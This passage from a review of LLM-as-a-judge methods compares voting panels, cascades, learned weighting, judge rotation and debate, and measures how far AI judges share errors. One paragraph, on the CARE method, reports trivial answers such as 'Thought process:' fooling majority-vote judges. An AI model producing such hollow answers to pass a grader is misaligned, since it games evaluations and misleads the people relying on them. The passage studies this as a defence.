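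The two tests' results may differ because the tasks differ. Judges can make scattered mistakes about facts, which a vote cancels out, but voting doesn't remove a preference they share in matters of taste.

Most of these judges date from before mid-2026. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested three newer ones, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, in a cascade, where a cheap classifier judges every item first and only its low-confidence cases go to an AI judge. Even when the confidence threshold was chosen in hindsight, no cascade beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 points on any of nine sets of items. With the same developers' more expensive models as the second judge, the gain was at most 1.7 points.

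Like a vote, a cascade needs a second judge that is right where the first is wrong, but these judges mostly erred on the same items. The cascades did save money, since the AI judges cost 16 to 357 times as much as the classifiers.

### Which single judge to compare with

Whether a panel looks useful can depend on which single judge it is compared with. For the tests by Cohere and Ai's team, the table shows the panel's score minus the average member's score, and the panel's score minus the best member's score.

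| Test | Lead over average member | Lead over best member |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (kappa) | +0.027 | +0.014 |
| TriviaQA (kappa) | +0.021 | +0.004 |
| HotpotQA (kappa) | +0.027 | −0.006 |
| Marked advertisements (percentage points) | +1.4 | −0.3 |
| Unmarked advertisements (percentage points) | +1.8 | +0.1 |

The panel beats its average member every time. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* also uses this baseline, and reports that a majority vote across models raised agreement with individual human coders by 0.07 on Krippendorff's alpha over the average model, about as much as a majority vote across the humans did (0.08). This comparison does not show whether the models' majority vote beat the best single model.

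The panel's average member is a fair baseline for a team that would otherwise pick a judge blindly. A team with human labels can do better by picking the judge that agrees with those labels most. However, published comparisons usually use the same labels to pick the best judge and to score it, so part of its lead may be luck, as with the highest of several Arena scores.

The advertising data allow a rough comparison between the panel and a single judge chosen for its results on different data. If a team had picked Gemini 3.1 Pro because it did best on marked advertisements, the model would have scored 49.92 on unmarked ones, compared with 50.43 for the panel. If the team had instead picked GPT-5.4 based on the unmarked advertisements, that model would have scored 47.85 on marked ones, compared with 47.87 for the panel. The panel scored higher both times, but only by 0.51 and 0.02 points.

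Finding the best judge can also take many labels. Suppose one judge is right on 83% of items and another on 80%, and exactly one of them is right on 15% of items. The team would need about 660 labelled items before the better judge's expected lead was twice its standard error, and it might have to repeat the labelling for the next task. In the tests by Rao and Callison-Burch, Gemini 3.8 Flash was the most accurate of the three AI judges on six of the nine sets and tied for first on a seventh, but it was the least accurate on chemistry answers.

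*LLMs as a Jury* concedes that voting does not beat the strongest member when the members are very unequal, but defends the panel because one rarely knows beforehand which member is strongest. This seems right, and it means that a panel mainly protects against picking a bad judge.

Choosing a panel's members carefully improves its accuracy only a little. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) compared panels of the five or seven most accurate judges available with panels in which at most two of those judges were replaced by ones that differed more from the rest. The replacements raised one measure of the panel's effective size by 25% to 56%, but raised accuracy by only 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points.

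### Learning how to combine the judges

A team with human labels can also use them to learn how much weight each judge deserves. JudgeMoE, the system by Liu and colleagues, does this for six small open models: two versions of Qwen, two of Gemma, Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 3 8B. Each judge gives a probability p_j(k) to every possible score k. A small neural network looks at these probabilities and gives judge *j* a weight α_j for that item. The combined probability of each score is proportional to

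exp((1/T) × Σ α_j ln p_j(k)).

With T = 1, this is a weighted geometric mean. The team chose T = 0.7, which shifts probability towards the most likely scores. A geometric mean sharply lowers the probability of any score that even one judge rates as nearly impossible. If three judges with equal weights give a score probabilities of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.01, the ordinary mean is 0.40 but the geometric mean is only 0.15. A bad judge can therefore badly distort the result unless its weight is small.

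The team tested the system on ten combinations of dataset and rating scale, and measured the rank correlation between its scores and human scores. Weighting the judges equally gave an average correlation of 0.304, compared with 0.341 for the best single judge in each combination and 0.383 for the learned weights. The learned weights clearly beat equal weights, but their lead over the best single judge could be chance (95% interval −0.007 to 0.088).

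After fixing the design, the team added six more combinations. Across all 16, the learned weights beat the best judge by 0.039 on average, and they did better in 12. This is better evidence, although several combinations use the same data and so are not independent tests.

Adding a good judge to a learned panel can make the panel worse. On one set of translations, COMET, a program built to score translations, had a correlation of 0.433 with human scores. A compact version of the learned panel had a correlation of 0.247, and adding COMET lowered this to 0.162. The team would have avoided this mistake by checking on separate labelled data, where COMET alone did best.

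*Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger gain. The study used ten judges, each scoring one quality, such as truthfulness or conciseness. The best single judge explained 35.3% of the variation in the target ratings, the mean of all ten explained 49.8%, and a neural network trained to combine them explained 57.8%. A simple linear regression explained 54.4%, so adjusting the scale accounted for much of the network's advantage over the mean.

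These figures provide little evidence about panels of judges who answer the same question. A judge that looks only at conciseness will naturally predict an overall rating less well than ten judges who cover ten qualities. A fairer baseline would have been a single judge told to consider all ten qualities, but the team did not test one. No real people rated the answers either. A large Llama model produced the target ratings by playing 14 characters, including a child, a professor and a chief executive, so the experiment shows how well AI judges can predict an AI model's ratings.

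A third use for human labels is to train a single judge. Ai and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, the worst judge in their study, on about 7,400 human choices for each condition. It then beat the best of the eight untrained judges by 2.4 points on marked advertisements and 5.4 on unmarked ones. On this task, training one judge on thousands of human labels helped more than adding seven judges. Some of the gain on unmarked advertisements came from learning when people call a tie. The trained judge recognised 53% of those ties, while the untrained judges recognised between 3% and 38%.

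### Giving each judge a share of the items

In the panels described so far, every judge sees every item. If the team only wants a model's average score, it can divide the items among the judges instead. *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rotation in which the first judge takes the first item, the second judge takes the second, and so on, returning to the first judge after the last. This costs no more than using a single judge.

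One experiment used 80 questions from MT-Bench. Three models, Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5.2, answered each question ten times. The same three models, plus Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, rated every answer from 1 to 10. Qwen came first when it was the only judge, but last when either Llama or GPT-5.2 was the only judge.

Suppose there are *n* questions, K judges and a budget of B ratings per question. Let σ_g² be the variance between a model's answers to the same question, σ_j² the variance between the judges' average scores, and σ_e² the remaining noise. Apart from the error due to the choice of questions, the variance of the model's average score is:

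| Design | Variance |
|---|---|
| All K judges rate each answer | (K σ_g² + σ_e²)/(nB) |
| One random judge rates each answer | (σ_g² + σ_j² + σ_e²)/(nB) |
| The judges rotate | (σ_g² + σ_e²)/(nB) |

If every judge rates each answer, the budget covers fewer answers. Assigning judges at random covers more, but harsh judges may by chance rate more than their share of the answers. Assigning judges in rotation also covers more answers, and it prevents this imbalance.

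For Qwen's answers, the three variances were 0.266, 0.947 and 1.486. With five ratings for each of the 80 questions, the standard error is 0.084 points when all judges rate each answer, 0.082 with random judges and 0.066 with rotation. The choice of questions adds the same error to each design, so the total falls only from 0.161 with random judges to 0.153 with rotation. Both are far better than using one judge picked at random, whose harshness alone would typically put the score off by about one point (√0.947), however many questions the team used.

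Zhu and colleagues measure each judge's bias relative to the average of all five judges, without human labels. Rotation therefore removes differences between the judges but not a bias that all five share. Each answer also gets only one verdict, so the method cannot show which answers the judges would disagree about.

### Judges who debate first

Some systems let the judges read one another's arguments and change their minds before the final verdict. This can spread a correct observation from one judge to the others. Suppose each of three judges has an independent 40% chance of noticing a certain mistake in a proof. With a simple majority vote, the panel would report the mistake 35% of the time. If any judge who noticed it could always convince the others, the panel would report it 78% of the time.

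A persuasive false objection can spread in the same way. After a debate, three identical votes may all rest on one judge's argument, so they can provide little more evidence than one vote. *When Agents Disagree* (Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev, 2026) reviews earlier experiments with debating models. In one, debate made answers more accurate, while in another the benefit varied greatly between tasks. In a third, models tended to agree with their own earlier outputs, which, as the review points out, also makes their answers less independent.

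Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Jury*, try to get the benefits of both methods. Their judges look for faulty steps in long solutions to mathematical problems. Each judge first lists faults without seeing the others' lists. In one version, a model then rereads the solution and merges the lists. In the other, the judges debate, and a moderator decides who speaks next. The moderator sees the discussion but not the problem or the solution, so that it doesn't become an extra judge. The team did not test whether this makes a difference. A fault makes the final list if most judges support it or if nobody contests it, so a single judge's finding can be enough.

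The team scored these systems by balanced F1, which is high only if a judge both catches faulty steps and leaves sound ones alone. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 71.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 69.5. A panel of three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open model that on its own was weaker than any of these, beat them by up to 12 points. The panel cost 8% as much as Opus when a model merged the lists and 16% as much when the judges debated. Because all three judges were the same model, the gain came from repeated attempts to find faults, not from different points of view.

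GPT-5.4, however, scored 83.9 on its own, and a panel of leading models that included it did only about as well, so the best member was again hard to beat. To learn whether the discussion itself helps, a team should also take a plain vote on the verdicts its judges gave before the debate.

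## Measurements of how far AI judges share the same errors

Shared errors could explain why panels of AI judges gain so little over their best member. To check this, several teams have compared judges' mistakes item by item. They found substantial overlap, though some of what they count as shared error is disputable.

### The same wrong answers

The simplest measure is how often two models pick the same wrong option when both miss a multiple-choice question. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured this on two public leaderboards. On the first, 71 models answered 14,042 questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same option 60% of the time, compared with the one third expected if they chose among the wrong options at random. On the second, 349 models answered 12,032 questions, most with nine wrong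 options, and the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

Two models can give the same wrong answer more often than random choice would predict because some wrong options are more tempting than others, including to people. But some pairs of models seem to agree too often for that explanation. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues know of no public link between the two.

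Models from the same developer agreed on wrong answers more often, by 2 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 7 on the second. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average also agreed on wrong answers more often, by about 13 points on the first leaderboard and 5 on the second. The team suggests that newer models may be converging. Another possibility is that strong models mostly miss questions with a very misleading option or a faulty answer key. They would agree on those even if they had little else in common.

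Shared errors also distort a single judge's scores. Suppose a judge answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly and grades other models against its own answers. A weaker model gets 600 right, 560 of them among the judge's 800. Both are wrong on 160 questions, and if they give the same wrong answer on 60% of those, the judge accepts 96 wrong answers. It also rejects the 40 right answers to questions it got wrong, so the weaker model's score rises from 60% to 65.6%. A stronger model gets 900 right, 770 of them among the judge's 800. At the same rate of agreement, its score falls from 90% to 81.2%, and the true gap of 30 points shrinks to 15.6. In real data, Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same developer, and underrated stronger ones.

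Their third dataset comes closer to open-ended judging. Twenty models rated how well a résumé fitted a job, and the team compared these ratings with human ones. For two models of average accuracy from different developers, the gaps between model and human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65. At that correlation, twenty judges would amount to 1.5 effective votes. The figure of 0.65 is probably too high, because an unusual human rating shifts every model's measured error by the same amount.

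*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions out of about 12,000 that all 37 models got wrong, sometimes all giving the same wrong answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, which the paper presents as knowledge that voting fails to recover. Some of that 98.4% must be luck, since when 15 models guess, at least one will often pick the right option.

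### Nine judges and two effective votes

Kohli measured shared errors in a panel that a team might really use, with nine judges from seven developers: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, two Llama 4 models, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The judges labelled 1,000 items from each of the three parts of ChaosNLI, which are MNLI and SNLI (inference items) and AlphaNLI (story explanations). The human majority served as the gold label. The judges also compared 1,000 pairs of answers from RewardBench, where the correct choice is fixed in advance.

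For each judge, Kohli recorded a 1 for every wrong verdict and a 0 for every right one, then calculated the correlation between each pair of records. On MNLI, the 36 correlations ranged from 0.161 to 0.603 and averaged 0.391. The judges were wrong on about 32% of items on average. If one of two typical judges was wrong, the other was therefore wrong about 59% of the time, instead of the 32% one would expect if their errors were unrelated. The formula for effective votes gives

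9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18.

Five of these judges would have provided 1.96 effective votes on average, so the other four together added about a fifth of a vote. Adding more judges of the same kind could not raise the number of effective votes above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

| Items | Majority of nine | Best single judge | Predicted for independent judges | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% | 2.18 |
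| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% | 2.35 |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% | 2.48 |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% | 1.99 |

The best single judge matched or beat the panel on every dataset, though nobody could have been sure beforehand which judge that would be. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best on SNLI and RewardBench, but it was right on only 68.3% of the MNLI items, well below the panel.

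All nine judges gave the same label on 319 MNLI items, and 29 of those unanimous verdicts (9.1%) were wrong. Kohli estimates that independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02% of their unanimous verdicts. Unanimous verdicts were still more reliable than split ones, where the majority was right only 63.1% of the time. On another 22 items, all nine judges were wrong but chose different labels. In about half of the 51 items that every judge got wrong, the judges leaned towards "contradiction", which was the correct label for only 16.5% of all items.

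Other ways of combining the judges' votes recovered little of the lost accuracy. Weighting each judge by its measured accuracy added 0.2 points on MNLI and nothing on the other datasets. The Dawid-Skene method did best on AlphaNLI, where it closed 11% of the gap to independent voting. A third rule, which gave less weight to judges whose errors were highly correlated, closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but lowered accuracy on AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 86.2%.

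### How much of the shortfall is real

The panel's accuracy fell 8 to 22 points short of the prediction for independent judges on the three inference sets, and 7 points short on RewardBench. To make the prediction, Kohli sorted the inference items into three groups by how much people disagreed about them, measured how often each judge gave each label in each group, and simulated judges voting independently at those rates. The prediction therefore roughly accounts for contested items being harder for all judges. Kohli attributes only 7% of the MNLI shortfall to this shared difficulty, or 13.5% with ten groups instead of three.

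But the method treats the majority label as the truth even when people were almost evenly split. If 51 people chose one label and 49 another, a judge cannot tell from the text which label won, yet if nine judges all choose the 49% label, the method counts nine shared errors. Of the 51 MNLI items that every judge got wrong, 36 came from the third with the most disagreement among human raters, and on 22, fewer than half the raters chose the gold label.

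The simulated judges avoid this problem because, if each is right slightly more often than not on contested items, their majority will usually be right even when the human vote was nearly tied. Yet in one of the three parts, a second group of a hundred people reproduced the human majority on only 86% of the items that Nie and colleagues relabelled. Independent AI judges are predicted to reach at least 91.7% on every part, which is more than the second group achieved on that one. The 22-point shortfall on MNLI therefore probably overstates what better judges could gain.

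The overlap itself is harder to dismiss, because it persists on items where people mostly agree. On the 179 MNLI items with at least 80% human agreement, the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes. The judges' errors were even more correlated, at 0.44, on RewardBench, which has no split human votes behind its labels. RewardBench is also the only one of the four sets that involves judging model outputs, and its judges only pick one of two answers. Correlations might differ when judges score long answers on an open scale. The advertising test showed that judges can share tastes as well as factual errors.

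Kohli also reports that people are about twice as independent as AI judges, with 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes for ten raters. The calculation simulates these raters by drawing ten of the hundred labels for each item, as if new people judged every item and all raters were interchangeable. Ten colleagues who share training and habits might be much less independent. The comparison also favours people because the gold label is their own majority vote.

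### Different developers and different prompts

In Kohli's panel on MNLI, judges from the same developer shared errors only slightly more than judges from different developers. The two same-developer pairs had correlations of 0.437 and 0.435, and the other 34 pairs averaged 0.389. The three most correlated pairs each combined judges from different developers, and the highest correlation was 0.603, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A panel of the best judge from each of the seven developers had 1.93 effective votes, fewer than the average of 2.09 for seven-judge panels drawn from the nine judges.

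Two pairs are too few to support firm conclusions about developers in general, and other data show a larger effect. Even in Kohli's study, the gap was 0.109 on RewardBench, more than double the gap on MNLI. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, tested twelve models on medical questions and found correlations of about 0.7 to 0.8 within a model family and 0.4 to 0.5 between families. Their measure gives higher values than a plain correlation of errors, so only the difference is comparable with Kohli's. Two models from one developer therefore seem a worse choice than two from different developers, though models from different developers may still make the same mistakes.

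Changing the prompt did even less. When Kohli reworded the question, reversed the order of the labels or made the judges' answers more random, the panel's effective votes on MNLI stayed between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the average correlation to 0.456, which cut the effective votes to 1.94, and it lowered the panel's accuracy from 72.0% to 69.2%. Kohli attributes this to shared reasoning amplifying shared errors. The reasoning may also have led the judges to read the texts more strictly than ordinary people do, which would count as a shared error when measured against human gold labels.

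### Thirty-two newer judges

Kohli's judges are old by 2026 standards. Li and colleagues repeated the measurement with 32 models from ten developers, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.6 and Kimi K3. The newer judges were no more independent by Kohli's method (the first row of effective votes in the table).

| Measure | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of all 32 judges | 68.6% | 86.5% | 93.0% |
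| Best single judge | 72.0% | 85.3% | 93.5% |
| Items that all 32 judges got wrong, out of 1,000 | 38 | 8 | 4 |
| Effective votes, counting verdicts as right or wrong | 1.97 | 2.23 | 2.00 |
| Human draws needed to match the label distribution equally well | 2.3 | 3.8 | 3.4 |
| The same, with an unlimited number of judges | 2.4 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| Human draws with equally varied errors | 4.2 | 6.5 | 6.5 |

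Here too, it would have been hard to choose the best judge for one task from results on another. Grok 4.6 was the most accurate of the 32 judges on AlphaNLI and the least accurate on MNLI.

The last three rows compare the panel with the label distribution instead of the winning label. Suppose 60% of people choose label A and 40% choose B. If one asks *m* random people, the squared error of the observed shares is, on average,

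(1 − 0.6² − 0.4²) / m = 0.48/m.

Suppose 60% of people choose A and 90% of the judges on a panel do. The panel's squared error is 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18. One randomly chosen person has an expected squared error of 0.48, so the panel is equivalent to 0.48/0.18, or 2.7, people. If every judge chose A, the panel's error would be 0.32 and it would be equivalent to only 1.5 people, although its majority verdict would be correct. Li and colleagues averaged each of the two errors over all items before dividing. On these tasks, the votes of two to four people would estimate the split in opinion as well as those of 32 models do.

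The team projects that more judges would barely help. Doubling the panel to 64 would add the equivalent of 0.04 to 0.12 people, and an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to 2.4 to 4.0 people. Both estimates assume that new judges resemble the existing ones. Each judge gave a single label at the least random setting, so a judge that leaned 60 to 40 towards A would still answer A every time. This format hides the judges' uncertainty, which may explain part of the poor match.

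The last row is higher because it measures how varied the judges' departures from human opinion are, regardless of their size. A bad judge can increase this variety. Among panels of the same size, variety correlated only weakly with matching the human distribution on AlphaNLI (rank correlations of 0.22 to 0.42) but strongly on MNLI (at least 0.96). In an extra test, 32 judges labeled 1,000 online comments as toxic or not, and the panel matched the label distribution only as well as 1.5 people would.

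These are still classification tasks, and the "people" are again random draws from each item's human labels. The figures measure how much the judges' verdicts add to one another on such tasks. They do not show that 32 models could replace three human raters.

### Choosing judges for what they add

If judges make the same mistakes, the most accurate ones may not form the best panel. Turkmen and colleagues first work out how much correlation costs. In their model, each AI model gets an item wrong when a hidden score falls below a threshold, and the scores of any two models have a correlation of ρ. With an unlimited number of equally accurate models, each right with probability α, the error rate of the best possible rule is

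Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) / √ρ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If each model is right 80% of the time and ρ is 0.55, the average in their medical data, about 13% of the answers will still be wrong. No way of weighting the votes can avoid this when the models are interchangeable, so any improvement has to come from models that differ.

Their method starts with the most accurate model, then repeatedly adds the one whose answers provide the most information about the correct label, given the answers of the models already chosen. On medical questions converted to true-or-false items, the method picked GPT-5-chat, GPT-4.1, Qwen3-235B, Kimi K2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, whereas the four most accurate models were all from OpenAI. Panels of five chosen by the new method had an average error rate of 16.3%, compared with 17.0% for the five most accurate models. On a set of general knowledge questions,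 panels of six had average error rates of 14.1% when chosen by the new method and 14.9% when chosen by accuracy alone.

The gain over a single model is similarly small. GPT-5-chat alone was wrong on 16.9% of the medical items in the run the paper describes in detail, so the five most accurate models together were no better than the best of them. A rule that put more weight on avoiding redundancy did worse than the new method. Its error rate levelled off at about 17.3% because it soon added weak models such as GPT-4.1-nano.

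The method also needs many labels. The team used about 6,700 labelled medical items to choose the models and to learn which verdict to give for each pattern of answers. With thirteen models there are 8,192 possible patterns, most of them rare or absent from the data. On the general knowledge questions, the combined verdict of all thirteen was wrong 17.1% of the time, more often than the best single model.

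Li and colleagues took a simpler approach, mentioned earlier, and swapped one or two judges. The five best judges on MNLI included three versions of Kimi. Replacing Kimi K2.5 and Qwen 3.7 Plus with GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Haiku 4.5, which ranked 18th and 24th, raised the panel's accuracy from 73.3% to 74.1% and increased the variety of its errors by 28%. The new panel also matched the human label distribution better. Across the three inference tasks and the toxicity task, the removed judges ranked 1st to 6th and their replacements ranked 15th to 32nd.

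Some of the gain in accuracy must be luck, because the team used the same 1,000 items to choose each panel from thousands of candidates and to score it. The gains on those items were between one and eleven items. When the team repeated the search on the full inference datasets with six of the 32 models replaced, the gains were 0.03 to 0.26 points, or at most about four items, while variety still rose by 24% to 48%. Replacing redundant judges therefore seems to make a panel more varied without reducing its accuracy, but nobody has shown that it makes the verdicts noticeably better on new items.

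The same data give a stronger reason to keep panels small. Together, the five most accurate judges on MNLI beat the full panel of 32 by almost five points and the best single judge by about one point, though these five were picked after their accuracy was known. In Kohli's panel, removing a judge raised accuracy on MNLI in six of nine cases.

### Estimating the shared bias

Another response is to keep the judges and try to subtract the errors they share. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) treats each judge's score as a mixture of the output's quality, noise, and hidden influences, such as length, that affect several judges. If some judges respond more to length than others, the correlations between their scores can reveal two separate factors. The method assumes that the factor with the strongest influence across the panel is quality, and gives more weight to judges whose scores follow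 that factor closely.

One check of CARE, on answers to questions, included an artificial judge that scored only length. CARE attributed this judge's scores almost entirely to a second factor, and those of the stronger language models and two human raters mostly to the first.

The assumption about the strongest factor fails when a shared bias varies more between outputs than quality does. In a simulation of this case, the basic version of CARE fell to chance level. A second version, which analyses how three groups of judges vary together, remained accurate, but the researchers had specified the groups and used a small labelled set to identify quality. If every judge weighted length and quality in the same ratio, no analysis of their scores could separate the two, just as none could with a single judge.

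Zhao and colleagues tested CARE on twelve public datasets with 11 to 20 small judges, none larger than 14 billion parameters. The headline result is a 26.8% reduction in error compared with majority vote on UltraFeedback, a set of scored chatbot answers. Majority vote is a poor rule for combining scores, and the reduction is 9% compared with a plain average. Across the six datasets with scores, CARE's average error was 5% to 33% lower than a plain average's. The largest gain was in predicting star ratings from restaurant reviews, which involves no model outputs.

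On the six datasets with labels or pairwise choices, the second version of CARE had a mean accuracy of 72.2%, compared with 66.7% for a plain average and 63.9% for majority vote. The basic version was no better than a plain average. The Dawid-Skene method came last at 61.6% and fell 15 points below majority vote on two datasets, as one would expect if it treated correlated judges as experts.

CARE also caught some crude attempts to fool the judges. When the answer consisted only of the words "Thought process:", a majority vote accepted it as correct 67% of the time and CARE never did. When the answer was only the word "Solution", a majority vote accepted it 56% of the time and CARE 37%.

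CARE looks for influences shared by any group of judges, whoever made them. This weakens Kohli's argument that it faces the same limit as other counting rules because judges from different developers are almost as correlated as those from the same one. But Kohli did not run CARE on the nine-judge panel, and Zhao and colleagues used much weaker judges, some of which hardly tracked quality at all. Ignoring such judges could account for part of the improvement. Zhao and colleagues also tuned CARE's settings on a labelled 15% of the data, so the method isn't quite free of human labels. They could have used those labels to pick the best single judge too, but their comparisons leave that judge out.

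## Testing an AI judge against people who disagree

Teams usually approve an AI judge by checking how often it matches a gold label. That label is a majority vote, which discards the raters' disagreement and makes the score hard to interpret. Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, imagine a company that wants a language model to find comments that break its rules. The model matches the majority of a panel of trained raters on 80% of comments, and the company concludes that it isn't ready. But if the raters often disagreed, any one of them might have scored no better. The 80% figure also doesn't show whether the model missed comments that nearly everyone would remove or comments that divided the panel.

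### When more than one rating is reasonable

Even a single rater may find more than one answer reasonable. When judging whether a comment is toxic, for example, a rater may be able to justify both "yes" and "no" because context is missing or "toxic" isn't precisely defined. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this *rating indeterminacy* in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. Most rating tasks use *forced choice*, where raters must pick one option, so the data don't show which other options they would have accepted. They propose letting raters mark every rating they consider reasonable.

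Suppose 30% of raters label a comment "toxic" when they have to choose between "toxic" and "not toxic". The share who would accept "toxic" as a reasonable rating could be anything from 30% to 100%. If three in ten of those who chose "not toxic" would also accept "toxic", the share is 30% + 0.3 × 70% = 51%. A platform that hides comments when at least half of raters would accept "toxic" should hide this one, although its gold label is "not toxic". Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices reveal what raters would accept only if the instructions cover every case where a rater would accept both ratings, for example with a "maybe" option for comments that could go either way.

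The format can also reverse the ranking of two judges. Suppose a team has 100 comments. The raters and both judges always agree on 70 of them, which are clear cases. On the other 30, the raters find both ratings reasonable, but when they must choose one, they give the writer the benefit of the doubt.

| Format | Raters on the 30 unclear comments | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick one rating | Not toxic | Not toxic | Toxic |
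| Mark every reasonable rating | Both | Not toxic | Both |

When everyone must choose one rating per comment, judge A matches the raters on all 100 comments and judge B on 70. When everyone marks all reasonable ratings, B matches on all 100 and A on 70. If the platform wants to hide every comment that could reasonably be called toxic, judge A will miss 30 of them. If it wants to hide only comments for which "toxic" is the only reasonable rating, either judge is adequate. Guerdan and colleagues think that whoever uses the judge should choose between these policies, but they can do so only if the judge reports every reasonable rating.

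Their experiments covered eight commercial models and 11 rating tasks, including toxicity, factual consistency and the fluency of summaries. The team asked each model about every item ten times in each format. It then picked the best judge by various measures of agreement with people and checked how well that judge filtered content and estimated how common a property is.

On the toxicity task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed most with people's forced choices. Mistral Small came seventh of eight by that measure but first when the team compared the full sets of reasonable ratings. Claude's decisions about which comments to hide were 30% less consistent with people's than Mistral's were. This gap was one of the largest effects in the study, and on some tasks both measures ranked the same judge first.

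The human side of these results is partly simulated. The datasets contained only forced choices, so the team assumed that some share of the people who chose the negative option would also have accepted the positive one, and varied that share. The differences between the models are not simulated. For summary fluency, the corresponding share ranged from about 0.1 to 0.53 across models, so the models cannot all resemble people.

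How much the format matters depends on how often people find several ratings reasonable. As long as the assumed share stayed below about 0.2 to 0.3, the best measure based on forced choices, Kullback-Leibler divergence, picked judges almost as good as those picked with the full sets. This measure compares the judge's label distribution with the raters', weighting each difference by the human shares. In one of the inference studies described earlier, raters could tick several labels but did so in only 17% of responses. On a task like that, a team that compares label distributions may have little to gain from the new format. Toxicity could be different, and a team would have to ask raters to find out.

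A team that already has a large set of forced choices can keep it, ask people to rate a small sample in both formats, and use the result to estimate what they would have accepted on the other items. In the simulations, 100 such items were enough to pick judges almost as good as those picked with complete data. The estimate assumes that people resolve unclear cases in the same way throughout a task. If they are lenient with unclear jokes but not with unclear insults, it could be wrong for both.

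### How many people a judge is worth

Resnick and colleagues keep forced choice but recommend scoring the judge against one randomly chosen rater at a time, then averaging the scores. If 60% of raters call a comment toxic, a judge that says "toxic" gets an average score of 0.6, the share of raters who agree with it. If the judge is scored against the majority vote of five raters instead, its expected score is 0.68, and this approaches 1 as the panel grows, even though 40% of raters still disagree with it.

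Scoring against the majority can also favour the judge that agrees less often with individual people. Suppose 40% of people would call each of 60 comments toxic, and 90% would say the same of each of 40 others. A judge that labels every comment toxic agrees with a random person 60% of the time, while one that labels none toxic agrees 40% of the time. But the majority of a large panel would call only the 40 comments toxic, so the first judge matches the majority on 40 of the 100 comments and the second on 60.

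This advice suits questions of opinion, and questions with a right answer where obvious mistakes do more harm than borderline ones. If there is a right answer and all mistakes are equally harmful, Resnick and colleagues recommend finding the right answer, at least for a sample of items. No fixed panel size guarantees the same score as testing against the right answers.

A score against one rater cannot be compared with a score against a panel. Suppose that on every item, 80% of people would choose the same one of two labels. A human rater therefore picks the more popular label 80% of the time, while an AI judge does so 75% of the time. If their choices are otherwise independent, the expected agreement is:

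| | With one other rater | With the majority of five other raters |
|---|---|---|
| AI judge | 65% | 72% |
| One human rater | 68% | 77% |

The human does better in both columns. But a team will wrongly conclude that the judge is better than a person if it compares the judge's 72% agreement with the panel to people's 68% agreement with each other. A fair comparison requires the same test for the judge and the people it might replace.

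*Rater equivalence* is the size of the smallest panel of human raters that predicts another rater's label at least as well as the AI judge does. To find it, the team sets aside one rater's label for each item, combines the labels of k other raters into a prediction of that label, and scores the prediction. The team repeats this for different values of k.

In the same example, one rater predicts another's label 68% of the time, a majority vote of three raters does so 73.8% of the time, and a majority vote of five does so 76.5% of the time. No panel can exceed 80%. A judge that picks the more popular label 90% of the time predicts one person's label with 74% accuracy (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2). That is about as accurate as a panel of four, which scores the same 73.8% as a panel of three if ties are broken at random.

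The result depends heavily on how the team combines the human labels, because a poor method makes the people look worse and the judge better. Resnick and colleagues tested how well votes on Reddit predict which of two images a person will prefer. When they used the raw share of votes in the human panel as a probability, Reddit's votes predicted as well as a panel of 11.41 raters. With a better method, Reddit's votes matched a panel of only 2.39. The raw share gave far too extreme probabilities, since with one rater it is always 0% or 100%.

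The better method predicts the next label from other items with the same pattern of labels. If 90% of the items with two "yes" labels and one "no" received "yes" as their next label, it predicts "yes" with a probability of 0.9. The team proves that, with enough items, no other way of combining anonymous labels gives the human panel a better score on measures that reward honest probabilities.

With this method, an early program for detecting personal attacks on Wikipedia was worth 4.24 raters, or 7.63 after the team adjusted its probabilities to match the observed frequencies. The margin of error is wide because adding another rater to a panel of that size hardly improves it. A program that rated the credibility of news events was worth 0.48 raters, so asking one person to rate half the events would have been as informative. None of these systems is a modern AI judge, so the figures show how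 the measure works but not what current judges can do.

### Leaving out one human at a time

A team may only want to know whether an AI judge can replace a human rater. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a procedure that gives a yes-or-no answer. It requires at least three human raters and, in most cases, 50 to 100 items.

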